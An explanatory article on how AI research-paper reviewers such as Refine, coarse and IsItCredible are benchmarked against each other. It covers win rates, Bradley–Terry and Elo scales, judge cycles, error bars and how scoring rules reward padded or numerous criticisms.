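# Benchmarks that compare AI reviewers only with each other: what their win rates show

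## AI paper reviewers and how they are tested against each other

An AI reviewer is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that reads a research manuscript and criticizes it. It does part of the work of peer review, in which experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Peer review catches errors before they enter the scientific literature, but it depends on researchers having time to read. The number of papers is growing at a historic rate, partly because language models now help write them. Companies and academic groups have responded with AI reviewers that anyone can run on a draft.

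Many of these systems give authors feedback before they submit a paper. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng say their system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, began with a student whose paper was rejected six times in three years. The student received comments about once every six months, which focused more on judging the paper's worth than on how to improve it.

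Makers of AI reviewers often cite a win rate as evidence of how good their system's criticisms are. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the system's review beat another AI system's review of the same paper. The judge is often a language model too, and often no human referee takes part. In June 2026 the company Refine announced a win rate of about 90% for its reviewer.

### What goes in and what comes out

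An AI reviewer takes a manuscript, usually a PDF, sometimes with a note asking it to concentrate on one part. It writes a review made up of separate criticisms, called concerns, each about one aspect of the paper. For example, "the control group is too small" is one concern, and "the abstract overstates the result" is another.

AI reviewers tend to raise many concerns. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, The Economist worked with Refine to check 100 economics papers that five leading journals had accepted in 2026. Several language models did most of the checking, and a person then looked quickly for serious errors. This process produced 4,158 flagged issues, about 42 per paper. One paper in ten contained at least one serious error, while the other problems concerned interpretation or mismatches between tables and text.

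The simplest AI reviewer is a single-shot reviewer. A general-purpose language model gets the whole paper and one prompt, such as a request for a referee report, and its output is used unchanged. A scaffolded reviewer is an ordinary program that splits the work into many calls to a language model, checks the results and merges them.

The documentation for *coarse*, an open-source scaffolded reviewer by David Van Dijcke, describes every stage of this process. In version 1.4.1, the program first converts the file into plain text. If the text comes out garbled, a model that can read images inspects it. The program then breaks the paper into sections, notes which ones contain mathematics and classifies the field. Next, it draws up review criteria suited to the field and, in parallel, searches the web for related literature.

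The program then begins its criticism. One call to the model looks for large problems across the whole paper, and another looks for gaps in its structure. Further calls review the sections separately and produce 15 to 25 detailed comments in total. If a section contains mathematics, an additional call tries to find flaws in the proofs. For some papers, another pass compares the claims in the discussion with the formal results. An editorial pass removes duplicates, contradictions and weak comments. The program then checks that each passage quoted in a comment occurs in the paper, and applies a stricter standard to mathematical content. The finished review has four to six broad issues, followed by the numbered comments, each with its quotation.

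Language models sometimes attribute words to a text that are not in it. The quotation check guards against this, but it cannot establish that a comment is right. Velikov makes the same point about the whole pipeline in *coarse.ink*, noting that a criticism may be mistaken even though a reader can audit how the pipeline reached it.

Scaffolding usually produces more comments. In *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, Tan (2026) got 23 comments on four papers from a single prompt and 68 or 247 from a scaffold around the same model. A scaffolded review need not cost much. According to the documentation of coarse, a typical review costs $0.25 to $0.50 for a paper under 20 pages and up to $1 for one over 30, although mathematical papers can cost more.

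An AI reviewer's name does not fully identify it, because the system can change between versions and with the language model it runs on. In version 1.2.2 of *coarse*, three simulated reviewers with different perspectives read the whole paper, the program combined their opinions, and a self-critique step revised weak comments. By version 1.4.1, Van Dijcke had replaced the panel with a single overview pass and made the editorial filter the main check on quality. Users also choose the language model. The default is from the Qwen family, but the program accepts models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and Nguyen, Hao and colleagues tested coarse and other systems across six models. A test result for coarse therefore applies to one version running on one model, and a benchmark must report both for readers to know which system won.

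### Precision, recall and the human baseline

A reviewer's list of concerns can be judged by its precision, the share of the concerns that are correct, and its recall, the share of the paper's known problems that it finds. If a paper has many known problems, a cautious reviewer that raises only one of them has perfect precision but poor recall. A reviewer that raises far more concerns may have excellent recall, but if many are false alarms, the paper's author will spend days sorting out the real errors.

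Both measures are easier to see when AI systems review computer code. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), the software company GitHub tests code reviewers on 219 proposed changes to public programs. (The AI reviewer company Reviewer3 has a separate benchmark for papers, also called ReviewBench.) To build an answer key, GitHub's staff gathered possible problems from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and judged them all by the same criteria. GitHub can then compute recall by counting how many problems in the key a reviewer found.

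Precision is harder to measure because an answer key is never complete. Suppose a paper has ten known problems and an AI reviewer raises 20 concerns, of which six match the key, nine are correct but absent from it, and five are wrong. Recall is six out of ten, or 60%. If only matches with the key count as correct, precision is six out of 20, or 30%. If the nine unlisted but correct concerns also count, precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%. GitHub reports both versions and uses an AI judge for the higher one, a language model that decides whether the unlisted findings are valid. The higher figure is closer to what an author cares about, but its reliability depends on the judge's.

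Readers need a human baseline to judge whether 60% is good on either measure. This baseline is how well human reviewers do on the same papers, scored by the same rule. A recall of 60% would be remarkable if experienced referees found 30% of the same ten problems, but poor if they found 90%.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be more valid for one conclusion than for another. For example, the number of concerns in a review can be valid evidence that the review is long but very weak evidence that it is useful.

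### The steps of a head-to-head benchmark

A head-to-head benchmark compares two systems' reviews of the same paper and picks a winner without using an answer key. Each comparison is called a match. The procedure has six steps, although some benchmarks combine or skip steps.

The organiser first chooses the papers. This choice affects the result, because drafts contain different errors from published articles and reviewing a theoretical paper takes different skills from reviewing a clinical trial. Even a careful sample involves such choices. GitHub, for example, gave larger code changes more weight than their real frequency would justify, because tiny changes leave a reviewer little to find.

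Next the organiser collects a review of each paper from each system. Access can be an obstacle. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was available only through a web browser when *ScholarPeer*, a paper on an academic AI reviewer of the same name, compared the two systems on a sample of 50 papers.

In the third step a person, or more often a language model, splits the reviews into individual concerns, so that reviews written in different formats can be compared in the same unit. One system may put three complaints in a paragraph of continuous prose where another would number them separately. Splitting takes judgement, because two related complaints about the same regression might be one concern or two.

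The judge then decides which concerns are genuine and which of those appear in both reviews. The residual concerns are the genuine ones that only one review raises. Suppose system A raises 30 concerns about a paper and system B raises 18. If the judge accepts 24 from A and 15 from B, and nine accepted concerns appear in both reviews, A has 15 residual concerns and B has six.

A scoring rule uses those counts to pick a winner. Under the simplest rule, the review with more residual concerns wins, so A wins this match 15 to 6. In other benchmarks, the judge reads two whole reviews and states which is better, either overall or on particular qualities, without counting concerns. The results table in *ScholarPeer* (2026) has separate columns for technical accuracy, constructive value, analytical depth, significance assessment and overall judgement.

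The last step is to calculate each system's win rate, the number of matches it won divided by the number it played. The result depends on how the organiser counts draws. A system that wins 30 of 40 matches, loses six and draws four has a win rate of 75% if a draw counts as no win, 80% if it counts as half a win, and 83% if the organiser discards draws. Draws can be common. The *ScholarPeer* table gives 36.0% and 32.0% for technical accuracy against the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. These are apparently wins and losses, which would leave nearly a third of the matches level. On overall judgement, the same pairing stood at 54.0% to 46.0%. On 50 papers that is 27 to 23, a margin that chance alone would often produce.

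### Refine's benchmark of June 2026

Refine is a commercial service founded by Ben Golub, an economic theorist at Northwestern University. *Refine (refine.ink)* (2026), an entry in an independent catalogue of AI research tools, lists a waiting time of 20 to 40 minutes per review, during which the system does two hours or more of computing in parallel. The code is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect the scaffold as they can with coarse. When the catalogue's compilers scored Refine in May 2026, they found no published systematic comparison with other reviewers.

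Refine filled that gap a month later with its own benchmark. The figures below come from a thread that relayed the results, not from its report, so they warrant caution.

Refine compared its reviewer with nine other AI systems, five single-shot and four scaffolded. Its reviewer won 94.8% of matches against the single-shot systems and 85.0% against the scaffolded ones. Weighting the nine opponents equally gives an average of 90.4%, consistent with the overall figure of about 90%.

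Refine's win rate is more informative when broken down by type of opponent. Refine failed to win 5.2% of its matches against single-shot reviewers and 15.0% of those against scaffolded reviewers, which are, as one would expect, the closer competitors. Its overall win rate therefore depends on the mix of opponents. At the same rates, it would win an average of about 86% of matches against one single-shot and eight scaffolded reviewers, and about 94% against eight single-shot reviewers and one scaffolded reviewer.

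The benchmark also counted residual concerns, which are genuine concerns that one review raised and the opposing review missed. Refine's reviews had an average of 28.1, and the opposing reviews had an average of 14.5. For substantive concerns, presumably those about the paper's content and not just its presentation, the averages were 22.1 and 11.8. Refine led by nearly two to one on both counts. It led because it raised more concerns, not because a larger share of them were substantive. That share was about 79% for Refine and about 81% for its opponents.

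A system can win nine matches in ten and still miss many problems that a weaker competitor finds. If the judge was right, a typical opponent noticed more than 14 genuine problems, nearly 12 of them substantive, that an author relying on Refine's review alone would have missed.

The relayed account omits the number of papers, the identity of the judge and the treatment of ties, all of which affect how reliable the result is. A win rate of ninety per cent over ten papers is a much less precise estimate than the same rate over several hundred, and a judge that mistakes confident errors for valid criticisms would inflate the score of whichever system lists the most criticisms. The opponents listed in the thread include no human reviewers.

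### What the makers of coarse and IsItCredible claim

Refine's competitors also claim to win. The first line of the documentation for one of them, coarse, describes a reviewer "that outperforms popular paid AI reviewers", with no test results beside it. The product's website reports a blind evaluation against Refine, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and Reviewer3, according to *Coarse (coarse.ink)* (2026), an entry in the same independent catalogue. Coarse's makers ran the test themselves and claim higher coverage, specificity and depth. The catalogue's compilers note that nobody has independently audited the test.

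Wheeler's *The race to the bottom with AI tools* gives a different account, naming the opponents as Refine and Reviewer 2, which is a different system from Reviewer3. The makers of coarse may have changed their comparison between the two accounts, or one account may be wrong. Wheeler states at the end of his post that a language model wrote everything except his closing note, so the post is useful for finding claims to check but is weak evidence for them.

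Neither account identifies the judge. "Blind" normally means that the judge did not know which system wrote which review. This prevents favouritism towards a brand name, but leaves open whether the judge was a person or a language model, and whether it could tell good criticism from bad. Blinding is also imperfect when a system's reviews have a recognisable format, such as coarse's numbered comments with attached quotations.

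IsItCredible sells reports from $5 and runs on Reviewer 2, an open-source pipeline. One group of model calls searches a paper for flaws, and a second group tries to verify them so that invented flaws do not reach the customer. According to Wheeler, the IsItCredible team compared its tool with five alternatives in *Yell at It: Prompt Engineering for Automated Peer Review* and claimed 15 wins in 20 pairings, a win rate of 75%. If the pairings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate would be about 51% to 91%. If they were split evenly among the five alternatives, each would have only four pairings, too few to rank the alternatives.

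The IsItCredible team ran this test on its own product. It is less clear who judged it. In the post, Wheeler says only that such benchmarks in general often use another language model to decide which review is better, and complains that this is circular.

In all three cases, the maker of a reviewer organised the comparison and its own reviewer won. This does not show that any of them cheated, since Refine and coarse could both honestly report wins if they used different papers, versions and definitions of a good review. A buyer could check whether a $49.99 review from Refine is better than a $1 review from coarse by verifying the criticisms in both, but as the same post points out, that can take as long as reviewing the paper oneself.

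### Better than other AI reviewers, or as good as a human referee

A benchmark that compares AI reviewers only with each other can test whether one is better than the others, but not whether it is as good as a human referee. Suppose a paper has ten serious errors. Nine AI reviewers each find the same two, and a tenth finds those two and one more. The tenth wins every match, so its win rate is 100% whether a competent referee would have found seven of the errors or none.

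There is a good reason not to use human reviews as the standard of correctness. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark built from 3,900 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, notes that human reviews often cover only some of a paper's important problems and sometimes contain mistakes. A benchmark that treats them as an answer key will penalise an AI reviewer for a correct criticism that the referees missed. This objection doesn't apply to using human reviews as a baseline, because the same judge then compares them with the AI reviews under the same rule, and the human reviews can lose.

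Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus model write a review to compare with each. The AI review won every pair when another language model judged, and 87% of pairs in a small random sample judged by three former journal editors. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, considers its headline claims unproven. Still, it makes the right comparison, and the results favour the AI. So the fact that Refine's benchmark has no human reviewers doesn't suggest that Refine would have lost to them.

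A language model beat human reviewers at Harvard, and Refine beat several language models, but these results do not show that Refine beats human reviewers. The two comparisons used different papers and may have used different judges, and a review that beats a referee's on one set of criteria can lose to it on another. To compare Refine with human referees, the same judge would have to assess both kinds of review of the same papers.

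## What a win rate between two AI reviewers measures

A win rate measures the distance between two systems by one judge's criteria, but not how good either system is. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, shows why. It gives each competitor i a single number, the score s_i, and sets the chance that i beats j at

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Competitors with equal scores each win half their matches against each other. A lead of one unit gives a win rate of 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%. To fit the model, an analyst picks the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

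### Why AI-only matches cannot place a human referee

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no win rate, because (s_i + 5) − (s_j + 5) is still s_i − s_j. The match results therefore determine how far apart the systems' scores are, but not how high or low the scores are overall.

Suppose AI reviewers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. A human referee who was not in the benchmark might score −1, below all three, or 3, above them.

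| Match | Referee's score is −1 | Referee's score is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73% | 73% |
| B beats C | 73% | 73% |
| A beats C | 88% | 88% |
| Referee beats A | 5% | 73% |
| Referee beats B | 12% | 88% |
| Referee beats C | 27% | 95% |

An AI-only benchmark can measure only the first three rows, which are the same in both columns. A million more matches among A, B and C would make those three rates more precise, but would not help determine which column is correct.

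Published ratings need a zero point, so analysts choose one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 language models at chess and sets the weakest at 0, which puts the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,648. A human player rated 1,648 would probably be a decent club player, but here the rating means only that the model is 1,648 points above the weakest one in the table.

Human reviewers can take part in the same tournament. Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, asked five experts to choose between anonymous reviews of 150 papers, some written by people and some by four language models. They set Claude 3 Opus at 0, which put GPT-4 Turbo at 0.558 and the human reviewers at 0.501. By the formula, GPT-4 Turbo would beat a human review about 51% of the time. Without the human reviews, the four models should have had much the same scores, but nobody could have known that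 the best of them was level with people. (All four are now obsolete.)

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) rated human and AI reviewers on one scale, using an AI judge and starting every reviewer at 1,000. The best AI system finished at 1,657, the top 1% of human reviewers at 1,316 and the average human reviewer at 540. Two of the AI reviewers, one prompted to be critical and the other to look at the big picture, finished below the average human, at 423 and 364.

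AI reviewers can also be compared with humans indirectly. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, describes researchers who rated a model through games against the chess program Stockfish. They had first calibrated three levels of Stockfish on Lichess, a website where people play chess, using bots trained to play at particular human ratings. Similarly, an AI reviewer that had already been compared with human referees could serve as a reference for other AI reviewers. The judge and the type of paper would have to stay the same across comparisons, and the errors in each comparison would add up.

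### Win rates as Elo points

The Elo scale used in chess expresses the same model in different units. A lead of d points gives a win rate of p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 301 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 |
| 94.8% | 18.2 to 1 | 504 |

Refine reported these rates against scaffolded reviewers, overall, and against single-shot reviewers. If each group behaved like a single opponent, the scaffolded reviewers would be 203 points above the single-shot ones and would beat them about 76% of the time. An organiser could check that prediction by comparing the two groups directly.

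An Elo gap of 382 points may reflect a small difference in quality that recurs on nearly every paper. Suppose someone could grade every review out of 100, and System A's grades were 1.3 points higher than B's on average. If A's lead varied from paper to paper along a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point, A would win 90% of matches. If the standard deviation were ten points, A would need an average lead of 13 points to win 90%. Both cases give the same Elo gap. If A found one more problem than B in every paper and so won every match, its Elo lead would be infinite.

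The judge's consistency also affects the gap. If A's review is always better but the judge picks at random in a fifth of matches, A's win rate falls from 100% to 90%. Two benchmarks with different judges can therefore produce different Elo gaps for the same pair of reviewers. A win rate is easier to interpret alongside a measure of the winning margin, such as the average numbers of residual concerns that Refine published.

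### How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the stronger of two systems would have the higher win rate against every opponent, so any shared pool of opponents would rank the two in the same order. Win rates from different pools would still not be comparable. IsItCredible's claimed win rate of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points over its opponents, and Refine's 90% to a lead of 382 over its own. If IsItCredible's opponents were 191 points stronger on average than Refine's, the two products would be equally strong.

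Real results may not fit the model. Suppose A beats B 40% of the time, A beats C 85% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. This could happen if A checks proofs, which C never does, while B is slightly better than A at most other things. Suppose the comparison also includes D, a near copy of C with the same results against A and B.

| System | Average win rate with C in the pool | Average win rate with C and D in the pool |
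|---|---|---|
| A | (40 + 85) / 2 = 62.5% | (40 + 85 + 85) / 3 = 70% |
| B | (60 + 70) / 2 = 65% | (60 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 66.7% |

B leads in the smaller pool and A leads in the larger one, although neither system has changed and B still beats A 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores have the same problem, because they rank systems by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

B usually beats A and A usually beats C, so the model predicts that B will beat C 89% of the time, but in the example B wins only 70%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain departures like this in language models' choices, for any language model or dataset in the study. The choices included moral dilemmas but not reviews of papers, so the effect may differ in size for AI reviewers.

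Voting theorists call a ranking method independent of clones if adding a redundant candidate leaves the ranking unchanged. Average win rates lack this property, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings also lack it. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that has it, partly to resist "clone attacks", in which someone skews a leaderboard by adding redundant entries. Near copies are likely even without an attack, because many AI reviewers run on the same few language models. Organisers can let readers check for the problem by publishing the win rate for every pair, not only the averages.

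### Cycles

Sometimes reviewer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and no ranking fits all three results. A judge can produce such a cycle without making a mistake, for example by comparing reviews on accuracy, depth and usefulness and picking whichever is ahead on at least two of them.

| | Accuracy | Depth | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

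Reviewer A beats B on accuracy and usefulness, B beats C on accuracy and depth, and C beats A on depth and usefulness. A's win rate would be 100% in a benchmark that tested it only against B and zero in one that tested it only against C.

AI judges do produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had AI judges compare language models' answers to the same instructions, taking three models at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap.

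The researchers compared 20 models, judging each pair in both orders. Once they averaged the results over many instructions, no three models still formed a cycle. Milder inconsistencies remained and affected the rankings. When the researchers ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, using each model in turn as that opponent, only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Most of the movement may have been between models next to each other in the ranking, since the ranking against a single opponent had a 95.0% correlation with one based on human votes. A round-robin, in which every model meets every other, raised the correlation to 96.4%.

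An AI judge can produce few cycles overall, where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but many on particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four AI judges and found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of all groups of three outputs. Still, between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle, and on the worst document 30.4% of the groups formed one. Repairing the cycles barely improved the overall ranking. They were more useful for identifying documents the judge could not handle.

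Better judges may not solve this. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier work found weaker judges less consistent. But in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5, a later model, in 15.3%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research in which consistency did not rise steadily with judges' capability and ties accounted for 85–90% of the violations.

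None of these experiments used reviews of research papers. If the pattern holds for those reviews too, cycles will occur mostly between systems of similar quality. They are then unlikely to explain a 90% win rate, but they could easily mix up the order of several tools in the middle of a leaderboard.

### How much chance affects a win rate

A benchmark uses only a sample of papers, so another sample would give a different win rate even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Error bars describe this uncertainty, but most published evaluations of language models leave them out, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for calculating error bars.

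IsItCredible won 15 of 20 matches, and an exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 91% for its true win rate. A system with a true win rate of 51% would win 15 or more of 20 independent matches about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would win 15 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. On the Elo scale, the interval runs from a lead of about 6 points to one of about 410, so IsItCredible could be nearly equal to its opponent or much stronger.

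For 15 wins in 20 matches, the usual textbook formula gives a different interval, 56% to 94%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve, but 20 matches is a small sample. If a system won all 20, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while the exact method gives 83% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks whose true scores they knew. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For independent results, they recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's, which are usually a little narrower than the exact one. Wilson's interval for 15 wins in 20 is 53% to 89%.

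All these calculations assume that the matches are independent, but matches on the same paper usually are not. When one system faces nine opponents, the organiser often uses the same review from that system in all nine matches on a paper. If that review misses the paper's main flaw, the system may lose several of those matches.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the within-paper correlation, which is zero when the result of one match on a paper doesn't help predict the others and one when all the matches on a paper have the same result. With m matches on each paper and a correlation of r, the effective number of independent matches is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. For example, if 27 papers have nine matches each and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so the 243 matches carry as much information as about 49 independent ones.

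For a win rate of 90%, the Wilson interval is 86% to 93% if the 243 matches are independent. If matches on the same paper have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 49 and the interval widens to about 78% to 96%. The organiser needs more papers to narrow it. Adding opponents helps very little, because even an unlimited number of matches on the same 27 papers would give only as much information as 54 independent matches.

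Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on three language-model tests with groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups made the standard error, the usual measure of random error in an average, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large. In the example of 27 papers, it is 2.2 times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide.

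### When a comparison between AI reviewers is enough

An author who has decided to run a draft through an AI reviewer only needs to know which one to use. A ranking of the available tools is enough for that choice, wherever human referees would fall on the scale. Miller similarly says that a language model's score on a test usually means little unless it is compared with other models' scores.

AI-only tests are also easy to run and repeat. An AI judge can compare hundreds of pairs of reviews without the organiser recruiting referees, and the organiser can rerun the test whenever a tool changes. Tyser and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge partly because collecting human preferences takes time. In a round-robin, a new entrant to a field of 20 needs 20 pairings. Xu and colleagues reduce this to about five, with nearly the same ranking, by choosing each opponent according to the results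 so far.

Both systems in a match review the same paper, so neither gets an easier one. Some faults in the judge matter less for a ranking than for an absolute score. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites evidence that judges with quite different rates of agreement with humans can produce nearly the same ranking, because a consistent bias can distort every score without changing the order. This only helps if the bias affects all the systems alike. For example, a judge biased toward long reviews will move up the system that writes the longest ones. Cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among close competitors matter little to a buyer, since any of the tools would do.

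The argument works for a buyer if the test included the tools on their shortlist, in the versions now on sale, and used papers similar to theirs. The judge must also reward what the buyer values, and the winner's lead must be larger than chance would explain. The argument doesn't work for a journal editor who wants to replace a referee, or for an author deciding whether an AI review is worth reading, because even the best tool tested may waste more time than it saves.

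A win rate is also not enough for choosing between tools with different prices. An author deciding between a $49.99 review and a $1 review needs to know how many more real problems the expensive one would find, and a 90% win rate could mean one extra problem per paper or 20.

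## How the scoring rule picks the winner

Two organisers could use the same papers, reviews and judge but name different winners if one only counted valid criticisms and the other also subtracted points for false ones. The simplest scoring rule counts only residual concerns, which are genuine concerns that one review raises and the other misses.

### The residual-concern count, step by step

Suppose a language model splits two reviews into separate concerns and merges duplicates within each, leaving 40 concerns from reviewer A and ten from reviewer B. The judge checks each concern against the paper and accepts 28 of A's and nine of B's. Six accepted concerns appear in both reviews, so the judge removes them from both lists. That leaves A with 22 residual concerns and B with three, so A wins the match. The 12 false criticisms in A's review and the one in B's don't affect the score.

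The count depends on how finely the model splits the reviews. If a paper omits standard errors from three tables, one review may mention this once and another may list each table separately. The second review gains two extra points unless the model merges the three complaints.

The organiser also has to define when two concerns are the same. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires both concerns to allege the same failure and to have the same condition for settling it. By that standard, a complaint that a theorem rests on an unproved lemma differs from a complaint that the same theorem lacks an analysis of convergence speed. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) counts an exact match if fixing one problem would also fix the other. In 59% of the matching errors that Jin's audit found, one concern contained the other's complaint plus independent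 demands.

If every shared concern in A's review corresponds to exactly one in B's, removing the shared concerns never changes the winner. Let A have V_A accepted concerns and B have V_B, with s of them shared. A's lead is

(V_A − s) − (V_B − s) = V_A − V_B,

which does not depend on s. In the example the lead is 19 whether the reviews share six concerns or none, so the winner is simply the review with more accepted concerns. Removing the shared ones does make the result look more lopsided. The full lists stand at 28 to 9, about three to one, and the residual lists at 22 to 3, more than seven to one.

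The same applies to Refine's averages of 28.1 residual concerns against 14.5. The overlap affects the ratio of nearly two to one but not the lead of 13.6 concerns. If each pair of reviews shared ten concerns, the full lists would average 38.1 and 24.5, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Of the 13.6 extra concerns, 10.3 were substantive.

### Padding and invented criticisms

Counting concerns has an advantage over asking a judge which review is better overall, because extra words don't raise the score unless they contain a new concern that passes the check. People who judge whole reviews reward extra words. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, showed this in a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews of ten papers without adding information, for example by repeating the summary in other sections,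 copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The evaluators were 458 of the conference's reviewers and senior reviewers who had not handled the papers. Each rated one review, in either its original or its padded version, chosen at random. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher overall on a seven-point scale. The largest difference on a single criterion was for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. Senior reviewers rated the padded versions only 0.39 points higher overall.

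Goldberg and colleagues also compared every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original. The resulting statistic was 0.64, where 0.5 would mean no effect. This would correspond to a 64% win rate for padded reviews over their originals, with ties counted as half a win. Under a residual-concern count, the two would tie at zero because each accepted concern would appear in both.

The count also gives no points for invented criticisms, as long as the judge recognises them as invented. If the judge accepted three of A's 12 false concerns, A would gain three points, equal to B's entire score.

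### What the count leaves out

Under this rule, a false concern leaves the reviewer's score unchanged if the judge rejects it and raises the score by one if the judge accepts it by mistake. A developer who wants to win should therefore make the reviewer list every criticism that has any chance of being accepted.

With a penalty for rejected concerns, adding a concern helps a reviewer's score only if it is likely enough to pass. Suppose a reviewer gains one point for each concern that passes and loses k points for each one rejected. Adding a concern with probability p of passing changes the expected score by p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

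The winner in the example depends on the rule:

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual concerns | 22 | 3 | A |
| Valid concerns minus false ones | 16 | 8 | A |
| Valid concerns minus twice the false ones | 4 | 7 | B |
| Precision | 70% | 90% | B |
| Expected valid concerns in the first ten, if the order is random | 7 | 9 | B |

A has 19 more valid concerns than B and 11 more false ones, so B wins if the penalty for a false concern is more than 19/11, or about 1.7, points. The right penalty depends on the reader. If checking a concern takes five minutes, A's list takes 200 minutes and B's takes 50. An author with a month before submission may gladly spend the extra two and a half hours to find 19 more real problems, but one who will read only ten concerns is better off with B.

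In Refine's relayed results, the figures for residual concerns count only those the judge accepted. Adding 12 false concerns to a Refine review would not change the average of 28.1. The share of residual concerns that were substantive doesn't measure precision either, because it also covers only accepted concerns, and precision depends on how many the judge rejected as well.

### Removing false criticisms from a review

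Zhang and colleagues built an AI reviewer, EquiReview-R, that revises an existing review before adding to it. It starts with the output of E3, an AI reviewer designed to find as many problems as possible. For each concern, it collects the strongest evidence on both sides and states what would settle the question. It then keeps, narrows, merges or drops the concern, but it must leave any serious unresolved concern visible. After this revision, it searches for missed problems twice, once without seeing the review and once by looking for topics the review does not cover.

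The researchers tested it on 271 recent AI papers. Because EquiReview-R makes about three times as many model calls as E3, they also gave E3 enough extra calls to match.

| | E3 | E3 with extra calls | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Concerns shown per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Papers with a major concern that should be dropped or narrowed | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
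| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Coverage of a shared pool of known issues | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

E3 used its extra calls to write longer reviews, which covered slightly more of the known issues and made slightly more unjustified major criticisms. EquiReview-R used a similar number of calls, and the share of papers that received an unjustified major criticism was 7.4 percentage points lower than with the original E3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 11.6). In a further test on pairs of papers, one with an inserted problem and one without, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the inserted problems and raised false concerns in 3.3% of the clean versions. E3 with extra calls found 96.7% and raised false concerns in 10.8%.

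EquiReview-R would get almost no credit for this under a residual-concern count. A perfect judge would discard the unjustified concerns in E3's longer reviews, so the result would depend on coverage, where E3 with extra calls is one point ahead. If the judge accepted some of those concerns, E3's lead would grow. Either way, the benchmark would favour the longer review, although an author would probably prefer the shorter one.

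The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because all three judges were versions of GPT-5.6 and may have made the same mistakes, and because all the papers were about AI.

### Severity and order of importance

A plain count gives an inconsistent table label the same weight as an error that overturns a paper's main result. In The Economist's exercise with Refine, about ten of the 100 randomly chosen economics papers had a grave error. If each had exactly one, about one in 400 of the 4,158 flagged issues would be grave. A reviewer that found only those ten errors would lose nearly every match to one that found all the other issues.

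Most of the other issues may not be confirmed problems either, because by Hindustan Times' account the human check was only for serious errors.

An organiser could give more points for serious concerns, but judges find severity harder to assess than correctness. Zhang and colleagues report that agreement between their two main judges was 0.74 on whether a concern was valid but 0.52 on how important it was.

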